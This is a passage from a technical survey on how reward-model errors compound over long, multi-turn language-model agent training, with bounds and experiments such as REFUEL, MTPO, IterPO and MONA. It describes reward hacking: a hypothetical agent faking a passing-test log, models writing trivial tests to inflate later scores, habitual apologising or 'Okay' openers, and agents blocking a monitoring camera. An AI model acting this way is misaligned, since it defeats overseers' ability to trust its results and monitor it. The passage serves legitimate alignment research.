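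With both error rates at 0.01, the agent loses at most 1 unit over 50 turns and 2 units over 100. No general argument can give a smaller bound. Zhu and colleagues give a one-turn example with two actions that are truly worth 2β and 0, where the learned reward gives both of them β. An agent that picks the worse action loses 2β, although each score is off by only β. Repeating this choice over H separate turns loses 2βH, which equals the bound. So reward error can accumulate, but it doesn't compound as long as the two error rates stay the same when tasks get longer.

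The square of the horizon is missing because the agent maximises a total. Suppose the reward model overrates the wrong edit at turn 12 by 0.1 but scores everything afterwards correctly. If that edit makes the remaining 38 turns worthless, the learned total includes 38 zeros, and an agent that maximises the total avoids the edit. Errors in predicted next states are worse, because one wrong prediction can change the expected reward of every later turn. If each turn is worth up to 1, Zhu and colleagues' bound on the gap between a policy's true and predicted totals is

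H × (reward error) + ½H(H−1) × (next-state error).

With both errors at 0.01, lengthening the trajectory from 50 to 100 turns raises the reward part from 0.5 to 1 and the next-state part from about 12 to 50.

The bound overstates the effect of errors that are the same for every history. If all scores are 0.3 too high, the learned reward overrates both policies by the same amount, and the agent's choices don't change. The arbitrary zero point of Bradley–Terry scores is therefore harmless if it is the same for every history, but not if it varies.

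A developer usually knows neither error rate, only the reward model's error rate on its training data. The loss can grow faster than linearly in the horizon H while that measured rate stays fixed only if something else also goes wrong.

### Errors measured on another policy's histories

Some earlier policy, π_D, produced the trajectories on which the reward model learned. To carry an error rate from those trajectories to a new policy π, one has to know how much more often π reaches each situation. Jia and colleagues define two measures of this. State-action concentrability compares single turns:

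C_sa = the largest value, over all turns h, states s and actions a, of d_h^π(s, a) / d_h^D(s, a),

where d_h^π(s, a) is the probability that π is in state s at turn h and takes action a, and d_h^D(s, a) is the same probability for π_D. Trajectory concentrability, C_traj, is the largest ratio between the probabilities that the two policies give to the same complete trajectory.

The average scoring error under the new policy is at most C_sa times the measured error, as with Spencer and colleagues' ratio for imitation. Putting this into the decomposition gives a loss of at most Hε[C_sa(π*) + C_sa(π̂)], where ε is the error rate on the data. This bound still grows linearly with H if both coefficients stay fixed.

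C_sa is never larger than C_traj, because many trajectories can pass through the same state and their ratios average out. Jia and colleagues point out that it can be exponentially smaller. Suppose a task's state records only the turn number and there are two actions. π_D chooses between them with equal probability, and the new policy always chooses the first. C_sa is then 2 at any horizon, while C_traj at 50 turns is 2^50, about a million billion.

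A language-model agent doesn't benefit from shared states in this way, because its state is the whole history. Its state and action on the last turn make up the entire trajectory, so C_sa is at least as large as C_traj. It can't be larger, so the two are equal. Jia and colleagues make this point about models that generate text token by token, and it also applies to turns. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) notes a related consequence, that a language model never visits the same raw state twice within one trajectory.

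Small differences between the policies then multiply. Suppose the trained agent always takes a particular action on each turn, and π_D takes that action 10 times out of 11. The likelihood ratio is 1.1 per turn, which becomes about 117 over 50 turns and nearly 14,000 over 100. Only about one in 117 of the old trajectories therefore matches the trained agent's choices throughout a 50-turn task. If the measured error is 0.0001 per turn, adding up the ratios turn by turn gives a limit on the learned reward's total error in scoring the trained agent. That limit is about 0.13 units over 50 turns and 15 over 100. If the policies were identical, the limits would be 0.005 and 0.01.

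These are worst cases for a reward model that learns nothing about one history from another. Real reward models generalise, so they may give almost the same score to two histories that differ by one harmless search. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, mention less strict versions of the coefficient, which count a difference between policies only if it could affect the output of some model in the chosen class. How far this helps on long trajectories depends on the reward model.

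Error can also grow faster without exponential ratios. Suppose the trained policy's action probabilities differ from π_D's by at most δ in total on every history. The chance that the two policies have diverged after t turns is then at most tδ. Zhu and colleagues use this to carry error bounds from one policy to another. If rewards are the only source of error and are off by at most 1 per turn, their result reduces to an added error of at most δ + 2δ + … + Hδ, as long as Hδ is no more than 1. With δ = 0.001, that is about 1.3 units over 50 turns and 5 over 100, so this bound compounds.

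The addition can come close to this limit. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance on each turn of doing something π_D never did, and from that turn on the reward model gives 1 to turns that are worth nothing. The expected overrating is then 1.25 over 50 turns and 4.89 over 100. This is Ross and Bagnell's argument with the reward model in place of the cloned policy, since here the scores are reliable only on familiar histories.

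*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds the same kind of growth in a different error, which arises when the old policy's data is used to predict the benefit of a policy update. Here the horizon is the number of tokens in the response. With a divergence limit of 0.0001 per token and a response of 4,096 tokens, the classical bound on this error is about 1,677, which is far too large to guarantee anything.

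The obvious remedy is to refit the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that if a reward model cannot match human preferences everywhere, even unlimited data from the starting policy generally does not make it the best reward model for the later policy. This is because the model fits human preferences best on the replies in its data, which the starting policy wrote.

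The correction from Ackermann and colleagues needs no new labels. It multiplies the training penalty for each comparison by an importance weight, which is the probability of the two replies under the current policy divided by their probability under the starting policy. On summarisation and chatbot tasks, it produced better policies than standard training. However, both tasks have a horizon of one, and the error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. If a comparison covers two whole trajectories of 50 turns, and the probability ratio is 1.1 for every turn, the weight is 1.1^100, or nearly 14,000. A few comparisons could then largely determine the learned reward. Ackermann and colleagues mention flattening the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biases it.

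### Optimization looks for overrated trajectories

Even with good coverage, the learned reward's errors on the trained policy π̂ aren't a representative sample. Training selects π̂ for its high total learned reward, and that total may be high because the learned reward overrates π̂.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works this out exactly for a model with five possible outputs. The proxy's average error on the original model's outputs is only about 0.05, but the rarest output, with a probability of 0.005, has a true reward of 0.1 and the top proxy score of 1.0. As the model puts more weight on the proxy, its true reward first rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, because the proxy is right about most outputs, and then falls to about 0.40. With best-of-n sampling, which picks the sample with the highest proxy score, the true reward peaks at about 0.68 and then approaches 0.1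 as the number of samples grows, because the rare output is selected nearly every time.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with three outputs, where the least acceptable one gets the highest score and the original model produces it 2% of the time. Careful validation on old data doesn't rule this out. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case where a model predicts the effect of a treatment with arbitrarily small error on historical data, but the treatment it ranks highest achieves nothing. This happens even though the historical treatments were random and the analyst tested the model on separate data.

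All of these examples have a single turn. A longer task can make things worse by giving an exploit time to recover the reward lost while setting it up. Suppose honest work earns 1 per turn, and the reward model scores it correctly. The agent could instead spend five turns, each with a score of 0, setting up a log that looks like the output of a passing test suite. Every later turn scores 1.1, even though the agent does no useful work.

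Over 50 turns, the trick earns a learned total of 49.5 and honest work earns 50, so an agent that maximises the learned total stays honest and loses no true reward. Over 100 turns, the trick earns 104.5 and honest work earns 100, so the agent uses the trick and loses all 100 units of true reward. The reward model is the same in both cases, and its error on old data is tiny if the old policy almost never built such a log. The decomposition still holds, because the error on the trained agent's own histories is zero in the 50-turn case and about 1 per turn in the 100-turn case.

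Pessimistic scoring tries to keep the learned reward from exceeding the true one. If this succeeds, the learned reward can't overrate the trained policy, and the loss is at most Hε(π*). Jia and colleagues describe methods of this kind, whose guarantees require the data to cover the best policy but not every policy that training might find. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes a practical approach, which is to train several reward models and use their disagreement to measure uncertainty. This doesn't protect against mistakes that all the models share.

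### Choosing one turn at a time

So far the agent has maximised its total score. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action on each turn, without regard to later scores, loses the protection that maximising the total gives against scoring errors. Suppose that at turn 12 the right action is worth 0.50 on that turn and the wrong one 0.49, but the reward model scores them 0.50 and 0.51. If each of the remaining 38 turns is worth 1 after the right action and 0 after the wrong one, the scoring error of 0.02 makes this greedy agent lose all 38 units from those turns. An agent that maximised its total score would choose correctly, because it would count the 38 zeros that follow the wrong action.

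The performance difference lemma implies that a greedy agent, which always takes the top-scoring action, loses at most μHp, where p is the fraction of the turns it reaches on which that action is wrong. A wrong score therefore has the same effect here as a wrong action in the classical theory, and the bound grows with the square of the horizon H if μ grows in proportion to H.

A more accurate score doesn't help if the turn's own value is the wrong target. Picking the highest-scoring action at each turn is safe if the score estimates the total reward that follows from an action when an expert takes over on the next turn. If that score is never off by more than ε, a wrong choice loses at most 2ε, so the total loss over H turns is at most 2εH. But a small ε is much harder to achieve for this score, because it has to predict a quantity that can be as large as the number of turns left.

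### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

The bounds above add up the sizes of the errors and ignore their signs, so they miss any cancellation. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. A random error is independent of the task and the output once the correct reward is known, as when a verdict is occasionally reversed at random. A systematic error depends on the task or the output, for example on a keyword.

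In one experiment, researchers added errors to a perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers and used it to train two small language models. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. When the checker instead accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write Python-like code and invent its output. Accuracy fell almost to zero, even though the checker wrongly accepted very few answers at the start.

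Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of such checkers in *Checking the Checkers* and similarly concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. They add that random errors can still lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed, and one model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed. Models also don't learn to exploit every error. In Egashira and colleagues' task, they didn't learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

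These experiments have one turn, but the distinction also determines how errors add up over many turns. If the errors on different turns are independent, average zero and have a typical size of 0.1, their total over H turns has a typical size of 0.1 × √H. If every turn has the same bias of 0.1, the total is 0.1 × H. Real errors are usually partly correlated, because one reward model scores all the turns and each turn repeats most of the previous history. With a correlation c between any two turns, the typical total is 0.1 × √(H + cH(H−1)), so even a weak correlation makes the total grow almost in proportion to H once H is well above 1/c.

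| Scoring error, 0.1 per turn | Total over 50 turns | Total over 100 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Independent between turns | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Correlation of 0.1 between turns | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Same bias on every turn | 5 | 10 |
| Independent, for the best-scoring of all trajectories with two choices per turn | at most 5.9 | at most 11.8 |

The last row shows that the square root applies only to a trajectory chosen without looking at its score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much the highest score among K candidates overstates that candidate's quality. If the candidates are equally good and their scores differ only by normally distributed noise, the overstatement is the standard deviation of the noise times the average maximum of K standard normal draws. That maximum is at most √(2 ln K), so it rises slowly with K.

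But the number of possible trajectories rises exponentially with the horizon. With two choices per turn, K is 2^H, and √(2 ln K) is about 1.18√H. The noise in a trajectory's total also grows with √H, so the product of the two grows with H. With a thorough enough search, errors that would have cancelled therefore accumulate, but they don't compound. Training samples far fewer than 2^50 trajectories, so the actual figure should be lower.

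This selection effect matters because a trained reward model is a fixed function, so it makes the same mistake every time it scores the same history. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy learned to keep apologising, until training collapsed. An agent with the same habit could apologise on every turn, and the overestimate of its total reward would grow in proportion to H.

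Averaging several judges removes only the errors that they don't share. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier models acting as judges carry about as much information as two independent votes. Collecting more data can also leave some error. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) analyses a reward model that is too simple to represent the true reward. The loss from having few comparisons shrinks as the data grows, but a constant loss from the misfit remains. This result covers only single replies. If the misfit adds a similar loss on every turn, the constant part grows in proportion to the horizon H.

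### What a limit on divergence buys

The KL penalty in the standard training objective keeps the policy near a reference, which restrains both the mismatch with old data and the search for overrated trajectories. On a long task, its effect depends on how divergence adds up across turns. Shani and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two policies' distributions over trajectories equals the expected sum of their per-turn divergences, where the expectation is over histories that the first policy reaches. The environment's replies add nothing to this sum because both policies face the same environment. A divergence of 0.01 on every turn therefore adds up to 0.5 over 50 turns.

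Pinsker's inequality converts this into a limit on scores. If a trajectory's total score lies between 0 and 1, its average under the two policies differs by at most √(KL/2). Combining the inequality with Shani and colleagues' lemma, a KL of 0.01 per turn gives a limit of 0.07 for one turn, 0.5 for 50 turns and 0.71 for 100. From 200 turns on, the limit is 1 or more and adds no information, because the averages can't differ by more than 1 anyway. The limit applies to the true reward as well as the learned one, so a 50-turn agent trained to stay within a KL of 0.01 per turn could have a success rate up to 50 percentage points below the reference's.

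The guarantee weakens only with the square root of the horizon when the total reward is capped. If each turn is instead worth up to 1, the possible shift at turn t is √(0.005t), and these shifts add up to 17 units over 50 turns and 47 over 100. The sum grows as the horizon to the power 3/2, so error may compound even if the policy stays equally close to the reference on every turn. A reward model reliable under the reference policy can become unreliable at the same rate.

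KL divergence is a fairer measure of how far the policy has moved than the largest likelihood ratio. Suppose the reference takes an action half the time and the trained policy takes it 55% of the time. The largest ratio is 1.1 per turn and 117 over 50 turns. But the ratio reaches 117 only if the agent takes that action every time, and the chance of that is about one in ten trillion. The KL divergence is only 0.005 per turn, or 0.25 over the task, which limits the shift in a capped score to 0.35.

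Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, proves a similar result for agents that plan with a learned model of the environment. When the total reward is bounded, the error in a policy's predicted value is at most the sum of two terms. The first is the probability that the policy enters a branch with a ratio above a chosen limit. The second grows with the square root of that limit times the model's error on its training data. Both terms are necessary. The bound can still be useful when the largest ratio is infinite, if the policy rarely goes where the data is missing.

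Developers usually set the penalty coefficient, β, rather than the divergence. The policy could avoid the penalty by copying the reference, so it never diverges so far that the penalty exceeds its gain in learned reward. If the total learned reward lies between 0 and 1, the divergence over the whole trajectory is at most 1/β at any horizon. If the learned reward can be as much as 1 per turn, the limit over H turns is H/β, so a developer has to double β to keep the same limit on tasks twice as long.

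The penalty also adds to the loss, by up to β times the divergence of the best policy from the reference. This term appears in Nika and colleagues' bounds for single replies. On a long task, the divergence is a sum over turns. A strong penalty can therefore protect an agent from a bad reward while preventing it from becoming much better than the reference.

### Imitation with a reward that keeps changing

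The decomposition suggests keeping the reward accurate on whatever histories the learner currently produces. One family of imitation methods does roughly this, and *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a game between a learner and a discriminator. The learner runs its policy in the environment. The discriminator then picks, from a fixed class of reward functions, the one under which the expert's trajectories outscore the learner's by the most, and the learner trains to close that gap. If the class contains the true reward and no function in it shows an average gap of more than ε per turn, the true loss is at most of order εH.

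Swamy and colleagues compare reward matching with behaviour cloning on a task in which one bad action at the start sends the agent over a cliff for good. With an average error of 0.001 on the expert's states, a cloned policy that errs only on the first turn loses 2.5 units over 50 turns and 10 over 100. In reward matching, the discriminator also penalises every turn the learner spends at the bottom of the cliff, so the same average gap allows only a 0.1% chance of falling, and the loss is 0.05 units over 50 turns and 0.1 over 100. They prove that the quadratic growth in loss for methods that match actions on the expert's states and the linear growth for reward matching are the best possible worst-case rates.

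Updating the reward also mattered in their experiments on simulated robots. Their method, AdRIL, keeps lowering the reward for behaviour the learner has tried that doesn't match the expert's. SQIL, an earlier method, amounts to AdRIL with a reward that never changes. Its performance collapsed on the tasks they tested, while AdRIL's did not. A reward model that a developer trains once and then freezes is in a similar position to SQIL, although it learns from preferences instead of demonstrations.

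The linear guarantee is hard to use because it assumes a fixed gap ε. Swamy and colleagues show that when the expert cannot recover from a mistake, a constant error rate in the learner's individual choices can still lead to a total loss that grows with the square of the horizon. In that case, the learner must make mistakes less often as tasks lengthen to keep ε fixed. The learner also needs the real environment or an accurate simulator, and it has to search over whole trajectories. With two possible actions per turn and 50 turns, there are about a million billion trajectories, compared with 100 separate choices for a method that trains on one state at a time.

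## What happens when an agent is trained turn by turn with a single-turn reward model?

Searching over whole trajectories takes a lot of computation, so developers of chatbots and agents usually avoid it. They take a recorded conversation, treat everything up to some turn as a fixed prompt, and train the model only on its next response. This turns a ten-turn conversation into one long prompt with one response, so every tool for single replies works on it unchanged. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes a common version that trains only on the last turn of each conversation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) still describes training on one reply at a time as typical.

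One problem with this shortcut is that the agent trains on recorded histories that another policy generated, but in use it has to continue from its own earlier turns. Behaviour cloning has the same problem, known as covariate shift.

The other fault is that each score leaves out what the user or the tests do after the response. A developer can correct either fault without correcting the other. The scores still leave out these later events if the current policy generates the histories, and scoring the end of the conversation doesn't make another policy's histories resemble the agent's own.

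### A low-scoring question that pays off

Suppose a user's request is ambiguous, and the agent can either answer at once or ask what the user meant. A single-turn reward model scores the answer 0.8 and the question 0.4, because the answer looks complete and the question gives the user nothing yet. But answering at once succeeds only half the time, while asking first leads to success 95% of the time. An agent that maximises turn scores will answer at once. If a task contains four such choices and all four have to go right, this agent succeeds 6% of the time (0.5⁴), compared with 81% (0.95⁴) for an agent that always asks first.

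Better ratings of single turns wouldn't help, because they are the wrong target. The damage is severe, with a 50% chance of a fatal mistake at each choice instead of 5%, but it doesn't compound, because the increase is the same at the fourth choice as at the first. The mismatch in histories could make it compound if the recordings contain few wrong guesses for the agent to learn to recover from.

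The value of asking also depends on what the agent does later. If it will guess at the other three choices, asking at the first raises its success rate only from 6% to 12%. If it will ask at the other three, asking at the first raises the rate from 43% to 81%. A label that correctly measures a turn's consequences under one policy can therefore be very inaccurate after training changes that policy.

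Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that ordinary preference data teaches models to guess, because annotators compare replies without seeing how the conversation continues. They tested look-ahead labels on factual questions, many of which have several readings. Simulated users replied to each clarifying question, a model gave its final answer, and the clarifying question was ranked by how many users got the answer they wanted. For comparison, they also ranked the clarifying questions with an off-the-shelf reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn comparisons. Llama 2 reached an F1 score (how well the final answers match the expected ones) of 32.8 with the look-ahead labels and 28.3 with the reward model's rankings. The gains were 5.6 points for Llama 3 and 4.4 for Gemma.

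These models always asked a question, so the comparison tests only which question they chose, not whether they should have asked one. The look-ahead labels also used the correct answers, which the reward model didn't have, so part of the gain may come from better information about the task. When Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model to choose between asking and answering, its choices matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, against 52.1% for random choices. It was better at recognising when a direct answer would do.

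### REFUEL and its baselines

Gao and colleagues' method, REFUEL, corrects both faults of the shortcut. Each iteration works as follows:

1. The current policy holds a conversation with a simulated user.
2. The software goes back to a randomly chosen turn, and the policy writes a second response to the same history and continues that conversation to the end.
3. A reward model scores both complete conversations. On average, the difference between the scores equals the difference in value between the two responses, counting everything that follows under the current policy.
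4. Training adjusts the policy to match these differences.

For a history s and two responses y and y′, the last step fits

(1/η) × [ ln(π(y|s)/π_t(y|s)) − ln(π(y′|s)/π_t(y′|s)) ] ≈ r(conversation with y) − r(conversation with y′),

where π_t is the current policy, π is the new one and η controls the size of the update. The formula comes from the usual trade-off between reward and KL divergence. The best policy under that trade-off multiplies the old probability of each response by e^(ηQ), where Q is the response's expected final score, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. The rescaling factor is the same for y and y′, so it cancels, and REFUEL doesn't need a second network to estimate it. If η is 1 and the first conversation scores 1.5 higher, the target is to raise the odds of y over y′ by a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5.

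Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on conversations of up to five turns, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model playing the user. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's response at each turn with the original model's, using 500 test prompts. The baselines differed in where the conversation histories came from and which turns the training covered. The cleanest baseline is REBEL, a single-turn method that uses the same update rule as REFUEL. The table gives the percentage of GPT-4's comparisons that each trained model won.

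| Method | Histories from | Turns trained | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL | Dataset | Last | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| REBEL | Current policy | Last | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REBEL | Dataset | Any | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL, first iteration | Current policy | Any | 54.6 | 53.6 | 57.8 | 56.2 | 59.4 | 56.3 |

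The version of REBEL closest to the shortcut does best on the first turn, at 60.0%, but falls to 48.4% by the fifth, where it does no better than the original model. REFUEL rises from 54.6% to 59.4% over the same turns. All four runs used the same reward model, so a better reward can't explain the difference. Correcting either fault alone raises the average by 2.7 points, and correcting both raises it by 4.8, so the two faults seem to lower the average by about the same amount and to be largely separate.

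With 500 comparisons, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The 11-point gap between the first and last rows at turn 5 is much larger than this error, but the 1.6-point gap between REFUEL and REBEL with its own histories could be noise. A second iteration of REFUEL raised its average win rate only to 56.6%.

Another experiment fixed the user's questions in advance and used a different reward model. On UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning and chat tasks, REBEL trained on the last turn of the dataset's histories earned a higher learned reward than REFUEL, 0.93 against 0.87. But GPT-4 preferred it to the original model only 70.4% of the time, compared with 79.6% for REFUEL. Judged by GPT-4's preferences, the reward model overrated the policy trained on the last turn. Looking ahead from the dataset's histories had helped in the first experiment, but here it led to a win rate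 of only 34.4%. On a second dataset, Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, the win rates for REFUEL and all three versions of REBEL were between 78.6% and 82.8%.

Five turns are too few to show how error grows with horizon, and both the user and the judge were language models. Win rates don't measure how much reward was lost, and the experiment had no agent trained on the true reward for comparison. REFUEL also has a theorem in which loss grows in proportion to the horizon H, if coverage of the best policy's histories and the error in predicting score differences stay fixed. But the theorem measures loss by the reward model's scores, so it doesn't cover mistakes in those scores.

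### Comparing whole conversations

While REFUEL changes how training uses a reward model, Shani and colleagues changed what the raters compare. They built an environment called Education Dialogue, in which a teacher model explains a topic to a student model with its own preferred way of learning. Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, compared complete conversations in place of human raters. The teacher and student were small T5 models, with 770 million or 3 billion parameters.

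Shani and colleagues' algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), starts with a preference model that predicts which of two complete conversations a rater would prefer. The policy is trained by self-play. A response at any turn earns credit for raising the probability that the finished conversation beats another conversation from the current policy, minus a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy. They prove that this process converges to a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats once the penalty is included. The preference model can represent circular preferences, which a Bradley–Terry reward cannot do because it ranks all conversations in a single order. For comparison, they trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on whole conversations and optimised the policy against it over all turns.

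They compared these methods with two single-turn baselines. In one, the rater saw two responses to the same history and had to judge them by their effect on the whole conversation. In the other, the software continued both conversations to the end, and the rater compared the results. They then used both kinds of label to train a policy one turn at a time.

Multi-turn training with the Bradley–Terry reward beat the two corresponding single-turn policies 60% and 59% of the time, as judged by a model smaller than Gemini Ultra. A variant of MTPO that mixes in the reference policy beat them 65% and 63% of the time. When Gemini Ultra judged the comparison with the first single-turn policy, the multi-turn Bradley–Terry policy won 55% of the time with the smaller T5 model and 82% with the larger one. The MTPO variant won 72% of the time with the smaller model and at least 93% with the larger one.

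The policy trained on labels from finished conversations won only 48.5% of the time against the other single-turn baseline. If the raters' poor foresight were the main problem, it should have done better. Shani and colleagues suggest another reason, that an estimate of a turn's value becomes biased when the policy changes during training. This happens in the earlier example, where asking one question adds 6 percentage points for an agent that guesses later and 39 for an agent that keeps asking.

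Another of their experiments comes close to the clean test of reward error because it includes an agent trained on the true reward. A car dealer negotiates with a customer, and the reward is the sale price. An agent trained on the actual price scored 58.4, and one trained on a Bradley–Terry reward learned from comparisons of whole conversations scored 53.2, a loss of about 9%. The comparisons were generated by applying a Bradley–Terry formula to the prices, so the loss didn't come from the form of the reward model. MTPO, using a preference model learned from comparisons, scored 58.6 and lost nothing. The experiment would have to be repeated at several conversation lengths to show how the loss grows with length.

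### If raters already look ahead

A good defence of turn-by-turn training is that the score for a turn may already take the future into account. A rater may prefer a clarifying question, for example, because it is likely to lead somewhere useful. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) develop this idea in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. Their earlier work found that people's preferences between stretches of behaviour depend less on the reward collected within each stretch than on how far the decisions fall short of the best available ones.

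If so, a model trained on these preferences learns an approximation of the optimal advantage,

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s),

where Q* is the expected reward after action a if every later choice is the best possible, and V* is the expected reward if the current choice is the best possible too. The best action has an advantage of zero, and every worse action has a negative one. At the first of the four choices in the example, V* is 0.81 and answering at once leaves 0.43. Asking therefore has an advantage of 0 and answering an advantage of −0.39. An agent that maximises this score one turn at a time will ask, although its training never considers a later turn. Knox and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why single-turn training has worked so well for chatbots like ChatGPT.

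A developer who doesn't realise that the scores are advantages might treat them as rewards and train the agent to maximise their sum. This is harmless with exact advantages, because the highest possible sum from any state is zero and the agent can reach it only by taking a best action every time. Learned scores are less safe because their zero point is arbitrary, so the best action could score 0.1 or −0.1 instead of zero. Even a constant shift matters if the agent can decide when to stop.

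Suppose every score is 0.1 too low, and giving up has a true advantage of −1. With 8 turns left, finishing the task properly earns −0.8 and giving up earns −1.1, so the agent continues. With 39 turns left, the same error per turn means finishing earns −3.9, so the agent gives up. If the scores are 0.1 too high, the agent gains by adding pointless turns.

Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds, where an agent can go round in circles. Over 1,080 runs, they compared maximising the sum of the learned scores with simply taking the highest-scoring action. The two performed differently in only 75. In 73 of those, the better approach was the one they had predicted from whether the best policy ends the task and whether some loop has a positive total score. An agent that can earn a positive total by circling has no reason to finish. Extending the comparisons with zero-reward steps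 after the end of the task moved the scores closer to the right zero point but did not fix them completely.

The defence requires raters to predict consequences well and for the right agent. The optimal advantage assumes that every later choice is the best possible, but a weak agent might ask a good question and then misuse the reply. If asking led to success only 40% of the time for that agent, it would do better to guess. In Shani and colleagues' experiment, turn-by-turn training did worse than training on whole conversations, even when the rater was asked to consider the whole conversation. The defence also doesn't address histories that another policy generated.

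### Putting the future into the score

In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) deliberately make the single-turn score a prediction of how the conversation will end. Their method, IterPO, has the current agent hold a batch of conversations, records how each one ends, and trains a model to predict the final outcome from a history and a response. Ordinary single-turn reinforcement learning then improves the agent against these predictions, and the updated agent holds the next batch of conversations. IterPO therefore updates the predictions after each change of policy, which Shani and colleagues' baseline with finished conversations did not do.

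IterPO was tested on six negotiation games, with four rounds of 400 conversations each. The score was the final reward, reduced by 10% for each turn taken to reach it. In five of the games, IterPO beat a version that trained each turn without regard to later ones. Its lead was small in haggling over a single price (0.55 against 0.54) and larger in three games with several issues to trade off, such as dividing books, hats and balls (0.70 against 0.58). It didn't help in dividing camping supplies (0.45 against 0.46).

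Jiang and colleagues also bound the loss in true return caused by errors in the predicted outcome. If the prediction is never off by more than ε and the optimisation is exact, one round of training can reduce the true return by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount per turn. For γ = 0.9, as in the experiments, this is 20ε. Since 1/(1 − γ) acts as the horizon, the bound grows linearly with the horizon, so the error doesn't compound. However, the accuracy assumption is demanding because it also covers histories and responses that the logged conversations don't contain.

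Looking ahead can be harmful when the reward can be manipulated. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on a two-step coding task. The model first wrote tests, which another model scored for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. It then wrote a program, whose score depended on those same tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning over both steps taught the model to write correct but very simple tests that made the second step easy. Its total score was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. When each step was trained only on its own score, the model earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

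In Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), an overseer judges whether an action seems useful for the future, and the agent maximises that approval one step at a time, so it gains nothing by setting up a later exploit. In a grid world where the agent could block the camera that monitored it, agents that optimised over more steps were more likely to block it. But when the overseer's foresight was poor, the agent had to optimise over more steps to do the task at all.

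MONA relies on a rater's foresight, while REFUEL and IterPO learn from outcomes. An agent that learns from outcomes can discover good strategies that no rater would have foreseen, but it can discover exploits in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues found that exploitation returned when they based MONA's approval on the outcome of letting a frozen model finish the task. MONA gives up some of the good strategies and still doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step. Farquhar and colleagues intend it for agents whose plans people can no longer evaluate reliably, and don't recommend it for current systems.

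### What has held up since

Later work supports the view that single-turn training makes models worse at conversation. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained this way often failed to revise their answers. When they got a question wrong five times in a row, they gave the same wrong answer all five times in nearly 70% of cases. *ICPO* (2026) finds that even training with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer, hurts performance in conversations that begin with an incomplete request, so an inaccurate reward model can't be the whole explanation. *MTSA* (2025) identifies the same covariate shift in safety training that uses only the last round of a dialogue, and trains on future rewards instead.

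However, multi-turn training has not solved the problem of a flawed reward. Baldo and colleagues trained a model to act as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. With single-turn training, the learned reward kept rising, but the score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of counselling conversations, fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

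They then let the agent write up to four replies in conversation with a simulated patient and trained it on the average score. The reward model's input now included the agent's earlier replies, so it might have penalised the repetition. But the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the learned reward kept rising, and the agent exploited some of the same patterns as before. This run trained the agent on histories containing its own replies and gave it credit for later turns, but the reward model still scored each reply separately, so the run doesn't show what a reward for the whole conversation would have done.

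A changing set of penalties did help. Every five training steps, another language model looked for habits that the reward model seemed to favour, and a judge deducted points for them. This kept the benchmark score high in both single-turn and multi-turn training. Retraining the reward model on about 15,000 examples of the discovered habits did not work nearly as well. The agent found mostly different ways to exploit the retrained model, even though that model's test-set accuracy was almost the same as the original's (78.6% against 78.5%).

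## Do reward models judge long trajectories less accurately?

The bounds in the earlier sections assume that the reward model's error per turn stays fixed as tasks get longer. If that error rises with length, even a linear bound can grow faster than the horizon. For example, if the error per turn on both policies' histories rises from 0.01 at 50 turns to 0.015 at 100, the maximum loss for an agent that maximises the total learned reward triples from 1 unit to 3, instead of doubling.

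Three benchmarks from 2026 give results by trajectory length. They all use recorded trajectories, so they measure scoring error but not the harm that error would do to an agent trained on the scores.

### Accuracy by length

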